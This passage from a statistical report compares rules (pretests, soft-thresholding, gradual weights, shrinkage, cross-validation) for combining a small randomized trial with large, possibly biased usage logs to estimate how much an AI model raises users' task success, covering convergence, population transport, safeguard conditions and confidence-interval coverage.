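Such a trial is too small for separate estimates by user type. Four equal groups would have about 25 people each, and the standard error in each group would be around 17 points. A group's logs could be off by 20 points and the difference from the trial could still look like chance, and a lightly tuned penalty would then give the logs almost all of the weight. If the groups matter, the evaluator could set a single weight from the overall discrepancy and use it for every group, though this assumes that the bias is similar in each.

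Like a pretest, the method treats the trial as correct, although Cheng and Cai acknowledge that a well-conducted observational study can be more trustworthy than a badly run trial. If control participants secretly used a chatbot, the method could shift weight toward the trial even though the trial is the flawed source.

The gain from k = 1 is useful but limited. With unbiased logs, it makes the running trial, which has 50 people per arm, as accurate as one with about 105. With a log bias of 8.5 points, the equivalent is about 64 per arm. With a bias of 20 points, it is about 41, which is worse than ignoring the logs.

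## Which other weighting rules compete with it?

The rule with k = 1 gives the logs less influence the further their estimate is from the trial's. The main alternative, soft-thresholding, gives the logs full weight until that gap reaches a limit, then holds their influence constant. In the running example, soft-thresholding estimates uplift at between about 18 and 25 points, depending on the limit, compared with 15.9 for the k = 1 rule. Another approach shares information between several subgroups, and a fourth chooses the weight by checking it against parts of the trial.

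### Subtracting the smallest plausible bias

The version of soft-thresholding that Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, call anchored thresholding begins by estimating the log bias. The obvious estimate is D, but subtracting all of D from L just gives T, so the logs would contribute nothing. They therefore subtract as little as the data allow:

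1. List every bias within c standard errors of D, where c is a cutoff chosen by the analyst.
2. Take the value in that range closest to zero as the estimated bias.
3. Subtract it from L, then average the result with T, using precision weights.

Suppose the log estimate L is 30 points and c is 1.96. D is then 18, and the plausible biases run from 1.2 to 34.8 points. Subtracting the smallest plausible bias from L leaves 28.8, and the weighted average of this and the trial's 12 is 28.5. The pretest would instead discard the logs and give the trial's estimate of 12.

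When the range includes zero, the estimated bias is zero and the rule simply pools, so with the original log estimate of 25 points it gives 24.8. In general, the estimate is

T + wD if |D| is at most c × sD, and otherwise T ± w × c × sD,

where w is the precision weight of 0.986 and the sign is that of D. The logs can therefore move the estimate by at most 16.5 points. A log estimate of 40 or 90 points would also produce 28.5, because the rule limits the pull of the logs but never removes it.

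In return, the estimate is stable. If the model group had 13 successes instead of 15, the estimate would drop from 24.8 to 24.0, whereas the pretest's estimate would fall to 8.

Soft-thresholding is a form of lasso, like Cheng and Cai's second version. It penalizes the estimated bias, so it can drop the correction, whereas Cheng and Cai's version penalizes the weight on the logs, so it can drop the logs entirely.

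### How small the bias must be for logs to help

The paper on anchored thresholding also gives a benchmark for any rule. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know the log bias but knows that it is at most B points. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest worst-case mean squared error anyone can achieve is, up to a constant factor,

variance of the pooled estimate + the smaller of sT² and B².

In the running example, this is about 10 if B is 3 points. If B is 8.5 points, equal to the trial's standard error sT, it is about 73, no better than using the trial alone. Pooling when B is below sT and using only the trial otherwise achieves the benchmark. The limit falls as trials grow, so pooling with a trial four times as large would require logs with a bias below about 4 points.

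Because the benchmark holds only up to a constant factor, it rules out very large gains when the bias may exceed one standard error, but not modest ones. At a bias of exactly 8.5 points, the k = 1 rule still reduces the error from 72 to 57.

An evaluator rarely knows B. Chen and colleagues show that, even without knowing B, anchored thresholding comes within a factor of about c² of the benchmark with high probability, provided that c grows slowly with the sample size. In practice, they set c to 0.5 or 0.6 times √(ln n), where n is the size of the smaller source. For a trial of 100 people, c is 1.07 or 1.29, and the running estimate would be 21.1 or 22.9 points.

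The simulations combined trials of about 250 people with observational data on 10,000, and compared each method's error with that of an oracle, an imaginary analyst who knows the bias. Without hidden confounding, the trial alone had 29 times the oracle's mean squared error in one set of simulations, while anchored thresholding had 3.6 or 2.1 times, depending on the cutoff. With strong confounding, the trial alone matched the oracle, and anchored thresholding had 2.2 to 3.1 times its error. This is close to the theoretical ceiling, which is about 1 + c² times the trial's error when the observational estimate is very precise. The extra error from biased logs therefore persists however large the bias is, and the method never reverts to using the trial alone.

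Chen and colleagues also applied the method to ten trials of diabetes and heart drugs that other researchers had imitated with insurance claims. In one, the drug reduced the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 1.63 percentage points in the trial and 0.12 in the claims data, and the combined estimate was a reduction of 0.43. All ten combined estimates necessarily fell within the trials' 95% intervals, because the method can't move an estimate more than the cutoff, c, standard errors from the trial's, and the cutoffs were below 1.6. The true effects are unknown, so these results don't show whether combining the data improved accuracy.

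### Regret relative to an oracle

*Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2024) compares rules with an oracle that is given a bound on the size of the bias but not its direction. The oracle uses the estimator with the smallest worst-case error within that bound. A rule's adaptation regret is the largest percentage by which its worst-case error exceeds the oracle's, over all possible bounds.

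The main example is the effect of an extra newspaper on voter turnout in historical US presidential elections. A robust estimate was 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. A second estimate, which needs a stronger assumption, was 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. The robust estimate corresponds to the randomized trial when estimating AI uplift.

| Rule | Worst-case error above the robust estimate's | Adaptation regret |
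|---|---|---|
| Robust estimate alone | 0% | 145% |
| 5% pretest | 87% | 134% |
| Optimal adaptive rule | 39% | 44% |
| Soft-thresholding, c = 0.64 | 25% | 46% |
| k = 1 | 15% | 68% |

The paper gives the pretest's regret as 118% in its text but 134% in its table, and the table's figure matches the paper's formula. By either figure, the pretest does much worse than the optimal rule, while soft-thresholding with a tuned cutoff does nearly as well as the optimal rule. Soft-thresholding is also more practical, because the optimal rule has no simple formula and needs a lookup table. The last row is the k = 1 rule under another name. It has the lowest worst-case error of the combined estimates but a higher regret than the two adaptive rules.

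For uplift, the counterpart of the newspaper study's second estimate is the pooled estimate, not L, because the second estimate was already almost as precise as any combination of the study's two estimates could be. The relevant ratio is the pooled variance divided by the trial's variance, which was 0.41 in the newspaper example and is about 0.014 in the running example.

Armstrong and colleagues give an approximate formula for the soft-thresholding cutoff that minimizes regret:

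c = 0.45 − 0.24 × ln(variance ratio)

In the running example, the cutoff c is about 1.48, or 12.7 points. D is 13, just above the cutoff, so the estimate is 24.5. With this cutoff, the regret is about 350%, and the worst-case error is about 3.2 times the trial's, compared with about 2.5 times for the pretest. This reverses the ranking by worst-case error in the newspaper example. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this happens when one estimate is far more precise than the other.

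Lin and colleagues recommend soft-thresholding over the pretest partly because of its lower worst-case error. Its worst-case error is lower with the tuned cutoff in the newspaper example, but not at the 5% level they use by default. With c = 1.96 in both rules and no limit on the bias, soft-thresholding always has the higher worst-case error, because it never fully discards the logs. They are right about its other advantage, which is that its accuracy declines steadily as the bias grows, unlike the pretest's.

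Minimizing regret is a poor goal for an uplift evaluator with very large logs. Regret is the ratio of a rule's mean squared error to the oracle's. With unbiased logs the oracle's is only 1, so a rule with a mean squared error of 4 looks bad, even though the typical errors are about 1 and 2 points, a difference too small to change most decisions. The rule that minimizes regret avoids this small loss, but its typical error can reach 15 points when the logs are badly biased, compared with 8.5 for the trial alone.

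As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest capping the worst-case error at, for example, 50% above that of the unbiased estimate. They illustrate this with two estimates of the return to a year of schooling, 0.102 (standard error 0.0239) and 0.071 (standard error 0.0003). Without a cap, their adaptive rules gave 0.071, at the risk of a worst-case error more than five times that of the unbiased estimate. They doubt a sceptic would accept this. With the cap, soft-thresholding gave 0.085.

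In the running example, the same cap requires c = 0.71. The logs can then move the estimate by at most 6 points, and the estimate is 18.0. The table compares mean squared errors over many repetitions of the example. The trial alone has an error of 72.

| Log bias, points | 5% pretest | Soft, c = 1.96 | Soft, c = 1.48 | Soft, c = 0.71 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 21 | 34 |
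| 3 | 31 | 10 | 12 | 25 | 38 |
| 8.5 | 90 | 65 | 58 | 51 | 57 |
| 13 | 146 | 135 | 113 | 76 | 74 |
| 20 | 175 | 248 | 185 | 100 | 89 |
| 30 | 108 | 331 | 224 | 108 | 87 |

The capped rule is at least as good as the pretest at every bias in the table, although the pretest does better at still larger biases. The choice between the capped rule and k = 1 is closer, because the capped rule does better up to a bias of about 12 points and k = 1 is safer beyond that.

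### Borrowing across several subgroups

With only one effect to estimate, there is one noisy discrepancy, which is little evidence of how large the bias is. In that case, no rule can beat the trial at every level of bias. With three or more effects, some rules can, if the goal is to reduce the total squared error across all the effects. Statisticians call this Stein's phenomenon.

Green and Strawderman (1991) used it to combine unbiased estimates with possibly biased ones, and Rosenman and colleagues (2023) developed related methods for trials and observational data. In the simplest version, there are K subgroups whose trial estimates are independent and have the same standard error, sT. The analyst moves every subgroup's trial estimate toward its log estimate by the same share of the distance:

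share = (K − 2) × sT² / (D₁² + D₂² + … + D_K²)

Suppose the evaluator divides the running trial into four user groups, each with a standard error of 17 points, and the logs exceed the trial by 5, 10, 15 and 22 points. The squared discrepancies add up to 834, so the share is 2 × 289/834, or 69%. If every discrepancy were twice as large, the share would be 17%. With one or two groups, K − 2 is negative or zero, so the formula does not support moving toward the logs.

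With four groups and unbiased, very precise logs, this rule halves the expected total squared error compared with using the trial alone. As the bias grows, the improvement shrinks toward zero, but the expected total error never exceeds the trial's. None of the rules for a single effect has this guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the total error across groups. If the logs are accurate for three groups but badly wrong for experts, the estimate for experts can get worse even as the total error falls. The guarantee also doesn't cover the average uplift across groups, because that average is a single effect. So the method suits an evaluator who needs a set of uplift estimates across user groups, but not one who needs a single figure.

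According to *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, these methods also depend on groups defined in advance and often assume that the average effect within each group is the same in both sources. That assumption could fail if volunteers and logged users with the same technical background differ in persistence. An evaluator could use several tasks in place of user groups, but if the same volunteers attempt all of them, the results will be correlated across tasks and the simple formula will not apply.

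### Choosing the weight on held-out trial data

The method in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* fits a single model to both sources. A loss is a measure of how badly a model fits, and this method minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − v) × (β − T)² + v × average of (Y − prediction)²

β is the uplift to be estimated. The first loss is the squared distance between β and the trial estimate. The second is the average squared error in predicting each logged person's outcome, Y, from their recorded characteristics and whether they used the AI model, with β as the effect of using it. Setting v to 0 gives the trial estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the log estimate.

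v is not the share of weight on L. If half of the logged people use the AI model and there are no other characteristics, v = 0.5 would give L a weight of only 20%, and the running estimate would be 14.6 points.

To choose v, the analyst divides the trial into, say, five parts. For each candidate value, the analyst fits the model to all the logs and four of the parts, then compares the resulting estimate with the trial estimate from the fifth. After holding out each part once, the analyst keeps the value with the smallest average squared difference and refits the model to all the data.

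This works poorly with a trial of 100 people, because each part has only 20 and its estimate has a standard error of about 19 points. The result also depends heavily on how people are split among the parts. Without recorded characteristics, half of all random splits of the running trial would give a combined estimate between about 15 and 20 points. One split in ten would give less than 14, and one in ten more than 23. Averaging over many splits would remove this variation, but not the noise in the trial itself.

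The paper's simulations used trials of 50 and 1,000 people. The method beat either source alone when the bias was fairly small, up to about 0.5 in the simulation's units with the small trial and 0.1 with the large one. With large biases and 50 people, it usually gave the observational data almost no weight, but occasionally enough to cause a huge error. The researchers consider such extreme biases unrealistic. Errors in uplift estimates would also be limited because success rates must fall between 0% and 100%.

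They then returned to LaLonde's job-training data. Using all recorded characteristics, they estimated an earnings gain of $1,671 from the experiment alone, $4 from one outside comparison group alone, and $1,282 from the two combined. Across 48 such analyses, the combined estimate was always closer to the experimental result than the estimate from outside data alone. This is weak evidence, since including the experimental result in an estimate pulls it toward that result.

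A better test used synthetic data modelled on the same sources, so the true effect was known. In that test, estimates from the experiment alone had a typical error of about $647.

| Recorded characteristics | First comparison group | Second comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| None | $652 | $655 |
| Earlier earnings | $748 | $768 |
| All | $734 | $617 |

The combined estimate did worse than the experiment alone in five of the six cases and improved on it by about 5% in the sixth. The experiment had 445 participants, more than four times as many as the running trial. These results give little reason to use cross-validation for a small uplift trial.

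The paper also proves that the method's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the trial's size, however biased the observational data are. But any rule with such a guarantee can improve on the trial alone by only a constant factor, even when the observational data are perfect. Anchored thresholding avoids this limit by letting c grow with the sample, but it loses the guarantee, so its worst-case error can shrink slightly more slowly than 1/n.

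### Choosing a rule for a small trial

For one uplift figure from a trial of about 100 people, the best candidates are k = 1 and soft-thresholding with a capped worst-case error, since neither needs extra trial data for tuning. The capped rule makes sense if there is good reason to expect a log bias below about 12 points. Otherwise, k = 1 is the better choice. The table compares each rule's mean squared error with that of the trial alone, using the running example where the earlier calculations allow it.

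| Rule | No log bias | Moderate bias | Large bias | What needs tuning | Trial data needed for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% pretest | Less than a third | Up to about 2.5 times | Returns to the trial's | Test level | None if fixed in advance |
| k = 1 | About half | Similar | At most 25% higher, then returns to the trial's | Nothing | None |
| Cheng and Cai's full method | Much lower if well tuned | Depends on the penalty | Close to the trial's if well tuned | Size of the penalty | About 1,600 extra participants in their simulations |
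| Soft-thresholding, minimum regret | About 6% | Rises above the trial's | Stays about 3.2 times as high | Cutoff | None beyond the standard errors |
| Soft-thresholding, capped | Less than a third | Similar | Stays about 50% higher | Size of the cap | None beyond the standard errors |
| Subgroup shrinkage | Lower in total | Slightly lower in total | Same in total | Choice of groups | At least three groups, each with a trial estimate |
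| Cross-validation | Usually lower | Often higher | Usually similar, with rare large errors | Weight on each loss | Whole trial, split into parts; unstable with 100 people |

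## When does the combined estimate converge on the true uplift?

As the trial grows, the pretest, soft-thresholding and the gradual weights all converge on the uplift of the trial's participants, however biased the logs are, but precision weighting usually doesn't. Convergence doesn't guarantee accuracy in a small trial. With 50 people per arm, the combined estimate can be less accurate than the estimate from the trial alone. The participants' uplift may also differ from that of the people the evaluator is worried about.

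### Why precision weighting converges on the wrong value

Suppose the true uplift is 15 points and the logs have a fixed bias of 10 points, so T converges on 15 and L on 25. If the trial and the logs grow in proportion, both variances shrink at the same rate and the precision weight on the logs stays at 0.986. The average converges on 15 + 0.986 × 10, or about 24.9 points. If the logs grow faster than the trial, the weight approaches 1 and the average converges on 25. As Cheng and Cai explain, precision weights depend only on how noisy each estimate is, so the average inherits the logs' bias.

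The exception is when the logs stay the same size while the trial grows. The trial then eventually becomes the more precise source, and the weight on the logs falls toward zero. But this takes a very large trial. With sL at 1 point, a trial with 5,000 people per arm would still leave 42% of the weight on the logs and 4.2 points of bias in the average.

### The proof for the pretest

The pretest reports T + wD if |D| is at most 1.96 sD, and T otherwise. When it pools, it differs from T by w|D|, which can't exceed 1.96 w sD. When it doesn't pool, it doesn't differ from T at all. So in every possible data set,

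|estimate − T| ≤ 1.96 × w × sD = 1.96 × sT²/sD

Because sD is at least as large as sT, this limit is never more than 1.96 sT, and it shrinks to zero as the trial grows. T converges on the true uplift because it is unbiased and its variance shrinks to zero. The combined estimate's error is at most its distance from T plus T's error, so the combined estimate also converges on the true uplift.

The limit of the combined estimate does not depend on the bias in the logs, so the proof is the same whether the logs are wrong by 5 points or by 50.

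The table applies the limit to the running example, keeping sL at 1 point. The last column gives the chance that the test fails to detect a 10-point bias.

| People per arm | Standard error of the trial, points | Most the logs can move the estimate, points | Chance that a 10-point bias passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 78% |
| 500 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6% |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Almost zero |

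With 5,000 people per arm, the test would almost always reject these logs, and the estimate would be T. The limit matters most for smaller biases, which can pass the test even at that sample size but add little error to the estimate.

### Soft-thresholding and gradual weights

Soft-thresholding moves the trial estimate by w × c × sD when D is beyond the cutoff, and by less when D is within it. The same limit therefore holds, with c in place of 1.96. The rule never discards the logs, but the most they can move the estimate shrinks with the trial's standard error, so the combined estimate still converges on the true uplift.

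A gradual weight moves the estimate by

w|D| = sT² × |D| / (sD² + kD²)

This is largest when √k × |D| equals sD, and it can't exceed sT/(2√k). With k = 1, that limit is half the trial's standard error, as before. Cheng and Cai's absolute-value version has a similar limit of about 0.54 × sT/√m. For subgroup shrinkage, if the evaluator caps the share at 100%, the square root of the summed squared movements across K groups is at most √(K − 2) times the standard error in each group.

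### What the proof requires

For the combined estimate to converge on the true uplift, the trial has to grow, but the logs don't. If the trial stays at 50 people per arm while the logs become infinitely large, the pretest's limit rises slightly, from 16.5 to 16.7 points.

The cutoff c must grow more slowly than the trial's standard error shrinks, as it does in Chen and colleagues' method. When a trial expands from 100 people to 10,000, their smaller cutoff rises from 1.07 to 1.52, while the standard error falls to a tenth of its original value. A fixed margin in percentage points would not work, because an evaluator who pooled whenever the two estimates were within 12 points of each other would keep accepting a 10-point bias, no matter how much data she collected. Similarly, k must shrink more slowly than the trial's variance, or √k would shrink at least as fast as sT and the limit would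 never approach zero.

Even a slowly growing cutoff can lead to large errors, although it makes the probability of pooling unbiased logs approach 100% instead of staying at 95%. *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2007) explains the problem using Hodges' estimator of a mean. This estimator equals the sample average unless that average is within n^(−1/4) of zero, where n is the number of observations, in which case it equals zero. It converges on the true mean for any fixed mean, but at a given sample size it can be much less accurate than the sample average. For 10,000 observations with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1. If the true mean is 0.05, the estimator is almost always zero, and its squared error is 25 times that of the sample average. With a million observations and a true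 mean of 0.016, its squared error is about 250 times as large.

Leeb and Pötscher prove that if an estimator identifies true zeros with a probability approaching one, its worst-case squared error grows without limit relative to the ordinary sampling variance. In an uplift study, the log bias is the quantity that might be zero. A pretest at a fixed 5% level avoids the problem because it keeps rejecting 5% of unbiased logs. The same problem arises with gradual weights, which can move the estimate by at most sT/(2√k). If k shrinks slowly, this maximum still goes to zero in points, but it keeps growing relative to the trial's standard error. An evaluator therefore has good reason to keep the cutoff, or k, fixed.

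Choosing the penalty by validation weakens the guarantee. Cheng and Cai's theorems cover penalties that shrink at a set rate, but validation can choose almost no penalty, as it did in their hormone analysis, and the bias then remains. Validation data from a very large trial would be precise enough to reveal a badly biased combination, but data from a trial of 100 people would not. A simple remedy is to set a minimum for k. If k is at least 0.1, the logs can move the estimate by at most 13 points with 50 people per arm and 4 points with 500.

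The trial also has to be unbiased. If secret chatbot use in the control group biases T, these rules converge on the biased value, even if the logs are exactly right.

### When the bias is about as large as the trial's error

Theorems about a fixed log bias describe trials so large that the bias is easy to distinguish from noise. Yang and colleagues also study a bias that shrinks at the same rate as the standard errors, so it never becomes easy to distinguish. A real bias would not shrink because researchers recruited more people, but the assumption is a mathematical way to study a bias about as large as the noise.

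If the bias in the logs stays fixed as the samples grow, the pretest eventually always rejects the logs, and the combined estimate's errors follow the same normal distribution as the trial's. If the bias is comparable to the noise, the pretest sometimes pools the logs with the trial and sometimes doesn't, however large the samples are. Yang and colleagues prove that the combined estimate's errors then follow a non-normal mixture of two distributions.

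Suppose that in the running example the log bias is 8.5 points, the same as the trial's standard error. The logs pass the test 83% of the time, and the pooled estimate is then about 8.4 points too high, give or take a point. When the logs fail, D is nearly always above 16.8 points. The bias accounts for only 8.5 of these, so most of the rest must come from the trial underestimating the uplift by roughly 8 points or more. The pretest therefore yields the trial estimate alone mainly when that estimate is badly wrong. The pretest estimate falls within 5 points of the truth less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 44% for the trial alone.

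If both sources were a hundred times larger and the bias a tenth as large, every error would be a tenth as large and the distribution would keep the same shape. The combined estimate therefore still converges on the true uplift, but its mean squared error remains about 25% above the trial's. Soft-thresholding and gradual weights avoid the gap around the true uplift, though their errors aren't normally distributed either.

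Oberst and colleagues explain that this middle range is the most dangerous because the bias is large enough to add substantial error but too small to detect reliably. In a simulation where the trial and the observational data were equally precise, all the rules they compared except anchored thresholding did worst when the bias was three to five times the trial's standard error. They also point out that the exact size of the bias matters in this range, so an evaluator can't use a theorem about how fast the bias shrinks to judge whether combining will help.

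A small uplift trial is in this range, because the log biases that are plausible in the running example, 8 to 13 points, are only 1 to 1.5 times the trial's standard error. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was only about 50% larger than the trial in the example. For trials of this size, a rule must at least converge, but its convergence isn't a reason to trust its estimate.

### Whose uplift is it?

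T converges on the average uplift of people like the trial's participants, so the combined estimate does too. Suppose 80% of the volunteers are beginners, for whom the model adds 10 points, and 20% have technical experience and gain 20 points. Their average uplift is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. If 60% of the people of concern have technical experience, their average uplift is 16 points. A larger trial with the same mix of volunteers would still converge on 12 points.

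Reweighting can correct this if the evaluator has recorded everything that changes the effect and differs between the two populations. Each experienced volunteer gets a weight of 3 (0.6/0.2) and each beginner a weight of 0.5 (0.4/0.8), which brings the average to 16 points. The reweighted estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on just 20 experienced people. Its standard error rises from 8.5 to about 12 points, as if the trial had half as many participants.

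This correction depends on two conditions, which Chen and colleagues state formally. The transport condition is that people with the same recorded characteristics, X, have the same average effect in the trial and in the target population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, trial] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, target]

The overlap condition requires the trial to include every type of person in the target population. More precisely, each type's share of the target population divided by its share of the trial must be finite. Here the highest ratio is 3. If the trial recruits only novices, the ratio for experts is infinite and no reweighting can recover their uplift. Colnet and colleagues note that researchers may then have to settle for estimating the effect in a subpopulation.

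When there are many characteristics, researchers usually estimate e, the probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the trial rather than the logs, and weight each trial participant by (1 − e)/e. If the logs are much larger than the trial, e is close to zero for everyone and the usual theory no longer applies. Chen and colleagues solve this by estimating e with a random sample of the observational data the same size as the trial. They use the rest of that data for the log estimate.

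An evaluator could instead reweight the logs to match the volunteers. If 60% of the people in the logs are experienced, this raises sL only from 1 to about 1.3 points, a small loss given how precise the logs are. But the combined estimate would then describe the volunteers. Cheng and Cai need fewer assumptions for this target than for the population in the observational data. To estimate uplift for attackers, an evaluator would also need to know their characteristics, and the trial and the logs may both fail to represent them.

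Transport can also hold for ratios but not for percentage-point differences. If a model multiplies everyone's success rate by 1.5, it adds 5 points for people who would otherwise succeed 10% of the time and 20 points for people who would succeed 40% of the time. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) develops tests on both scales for whether two conflicting trials can be reconciled. The tests allow for unmeasured characteristics that change the effect, provided researchers have measured suitable proxies for them. In an uplift study, time spent on an earlier unaided task might serve as a proxy for persistence.

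### Why the discrepancy can mislead

If the people in the logs differ from the volunteers, D does not converge on confounding alone. It converges on

confounding + (uplift of people in the logs − uplift of volunteers)

In the example, people like those in the logs have a true uplift of 16 points. If confounding adds 9 points, the log estimate L is 25 and D is 13, of which 4 points reflect a real difference in uplift. For an evaluator interested in the model's users, L is 9 points too high and T is 4 points too low. Moving all the way from L to T would reduce the size of the error from 9 points to 4, and a larger trial wouldn't reduce it further.

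The two components can also cancel. Suppose the model adds only 5 points for logged users, because most of them can already do the task, and confounding adds 7. L is then 12 points, the same as T, so D is zero. The combined estimate is right for volunteers, but the evaluator might conclude from the agreement that it is also right for users, whose uplift is less than half as large.

Medical research has the same problem. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (2026) presents a way to infer a hidden factor in patients' prognosis and balance it between treatment groups. It cautions that even with better control of confounding, observational estimates may differ from trial results because of eligibility rules, treatment definitions and length of follow-up. One of its benchmark trials used an outcome specific to that trial. Uplift estimates would differ in a similar way if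 the trial counted finished laboratory work and the logs counted useful-looking answers.

### Separating confounding from differing effects

*Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) proposes a test that researchers can apply in two steps. They first compare several randomized trials. Randomization rules out confounding, so if people with the same recorded characteristics benefit more in one trial than in another, something unrecorded must be changing the effect. If the trials agree, the researchers then compare them with the observational data. A difference at this step would suggest that the observational data are confounded.

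The test uses a doubly robust method to estimate the effect at each site for people with given characteristics. It then combines the differences between sites, and their squares, into a single statistic. Armendariz and Huber simulated two sites and 100 recorded characteristics, repeating each scenario 1,000 times. The table shows how often the test rejected the hypothesis of equal effects. It should reject 5% of the time when the effects are equal.

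| Scenario | 500 people | 2,000 people | 8,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials only, same effects | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Trials only, different effects | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Trial and observational data, no problem | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| Confounding only | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Different effects only | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Confounding and different effects | 15% | 90% | 100% |

The test works well in large samples when only one problem is present, either confounding or differing effects. With 500 people and both problems, it rejected equal effects 15% of the time, about as often as when neither was present. Confounding alone raised the average test statistic and differing effects alone lowered it, so together they partly cancelled. With 8,000 people the test always detected a difference, but Armendariz and Huber acknowledge that it can't attribute the difference to either problem when both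 are present.

They also applied the first step to the International Stroke Trial, treating 31 countries as separate trials of aspirin. Even with 18,189 patients, the result depended on how they handled poor overlap. The test rejected equal effects (p = 0.046) under their usual rule for excluding patients whose characteristics were rare in a given country, but not under a stricter rule that left an effective sample of 9,349 (p = 0.706).

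An uplift evaluator would usually have one trial of about 100 people, so she couldn't carry out the first step. Even if she had two such trials, comparing them would have little power to detect a difference in effect. Agreement might also be falsely reassuring, because trials that recruited similar people can agree even if the effect depends on something unrecorded. Two trials of undergraduates could easily agree for this reason, which would be little evidence about attackers. Recruiting groups that differ in skill and persistence would be more informative.

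Effects may differ between trials even when the researchers are careful. Armendariz and Huber cite a comparison of two large trials, neither of which had confounding, where machine-learning estimates of individual effects did not replicate from one trial to the other.

### Model version, safeguards and elicitation

Trials and logs can also involve different kinds of access to the model. Hong and colleagues turned safety filters off, while logs normally record use of a model with its safeguards on. Suppose uplift is 15 points without safeguards, and the deployed safeguards prevent one person in three from getting any help. If the people helped are otherwise typical, the deployed model's uplift is 10 points. Even with no confounding, D would converge on −5, and the combined estimate would converge on 15. That figure is right for people who can bypass the safeguards but too high for people with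 ordinary access. If confounding added 5 points to the log estimate, D would be zero and would not show the difference in access.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) defines uplift as the change from a stated reference condition and includes the access conditions in that definition. It also separates the model provider's refusals from the actions of any filter added afterwards, because overall refusal rates can make it look as if the filter stopped requests that the provider had already refused.

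That distinction changed the interpretation of one experiment with biology questions. Two combinations of a Claude Opus model and an added filter met a preset standard for intervening more often on dual-use questions than on matched harmless ones. The provider's own refusals accounted for a gap of 55.3 percentage points between the two kinds of question. The filters changed that gap by −4.3 and 0.0 points, so neither widened it. Mahato measured refusals and benchmark answers rather than what people achieved, so these figures aren't estimates of human uplift. But separating the provider's refusals from the filter's effect in the same way would help an evaluator describe the access each logged user had.

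Convergence also depends on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting the best performance from a model, which includes prompts, tools, training and time. Volunteers with four hours of training and users with months of practice receive different treatments, even if they use the same model. An evaluator can match users to volunteers on experience and tools, and restrict the logs to the model version and safeguards that the trial used.

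Reweighting volunteers can't correct for a change of model if none of them used the newer version, because there is no one to give more weight to. The estimand therefore has to specify the model version, safeguards and elicitation as well as the people and the task.

Developers replace models within months, which limits how large a real trial can grow. The evaluator could keep recruiting after the model changes, but the estimate would then converge on the average uplift across versions. That average would be a lower bound on the newest model's uplift only if each version helped at least as much as the one before, and stricter safeguards could make a newer version help less.

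## What confidence interval can be reported when the log bias is unknown?

An evaluator who can't bound the log bias can do little better than report the trial's own confidence interval, which runs from −4.6 to 28.6 points in the running example. Shorter intervals depend on an assumption about how biased the logs could be. For a safety decision, the evaluator mainly needs to bound how far the logs could understate uplift.

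### How the usual interval fails after a pretest

In the running example, the logs pass the 5% pretest, and the pooled estimate is 24.8 points with a nominal standard error of 1.0. The usual 95% interval is 22.9 to 26.8. If the true uplift equals the trial's estimate of 12 points, the interval's lower end is almost 11 points too high.

The table shows how often the usual interval would contain the true uplift if the example were repeated many times. The evaluator uses the pooled interval when the logs pass the test and the trial's interval when they fail.

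| Log bias, points | Chance that the nominal 95% interval contains the true uplift |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4.5 | 6% |
| 8.5 | 14% |
| 13 | 30% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 30 | 91% |

The worst case is a bias of only about 4.5 points. With that bias, the logs pass the test 92% of the time, and the pooled interval extends less than 2 points either side of the estimate, so it almost never contains the true uplift.

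Even when the logs are unbiased, the interval's coverage is 91% instead of 95%. The logs fail the pretest only when D is more than 16.8 points from zero, and because they are so precise, nearly all of that gap is error in the trial. The evaluator therefore falls back on the trial in exactly the repetitions where the trial's interval misses the true value. The standard formula assumes that the choice of estimator is independent of the errors in the data, but the pretest uses the same data to make that choice.

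The problem also occurs in applied work. *The large sample coverage probability of confidence intervals in general regression models* (2017) examines a published method for estimating how recent use of oral contraceptives changes the odds of a heart attack. The analyst first tests whether two terms can be dropped from the model, then computes a nominal 95% interval. That interval can contain the true value as little as 33% of the time, depending on the true size of the two terms. The paper recommends skipping the test and using the interval from the full model. Here, that corresponds to using the trial alone.

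*The impact of a Hausman pretest on the coverage probability* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about a common test for choosing between two regression models. It finds that raising the test's level from 5% to 50%, so that it rejects more readily, brings the interval's coverage much closer to its stated confidence in many cases. That would not be enough here, because a 50% test raises the worst-case coverage in the running example from 6% to only about 50%.

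### Why the bootstrap doesn't repair it

Yang and colleagues prove that the bootstrap, a common way to get an interval when no formula is available, fails for their pretest estimator, even in large samples. In the bootstrap, the analyst draws many new samples from the data with replacement, repeats the whole analysis on each, including the pretest, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The method fails here because the estimate jumps when the pretest result changes.

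In the running example, the resampled values of D vary around the observed 13 points, as if 13 were the true log bias. This happens to give a cautious interval, from about −5 to 27 points. But if the true bias is 4 points, chance makes the trial estimate higher than the log estimate about a third of the time. In those cases, the resamples vary around a downward log bias, and the interval starts just below the pooled estimate and extends upward, away from the true uplift. Overall, the bootstrap interval would contain the true uplift only about 70% of the time.

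### Why no other method can do much better

Chen and colleagues prove that the difficulty isn't specific to pretests. Let B be the largest log bias for which an interval must remain valid. Then its average length satisfies

length ≥ constant × (standard error of the pooled estimate + the smaller of sT and B)

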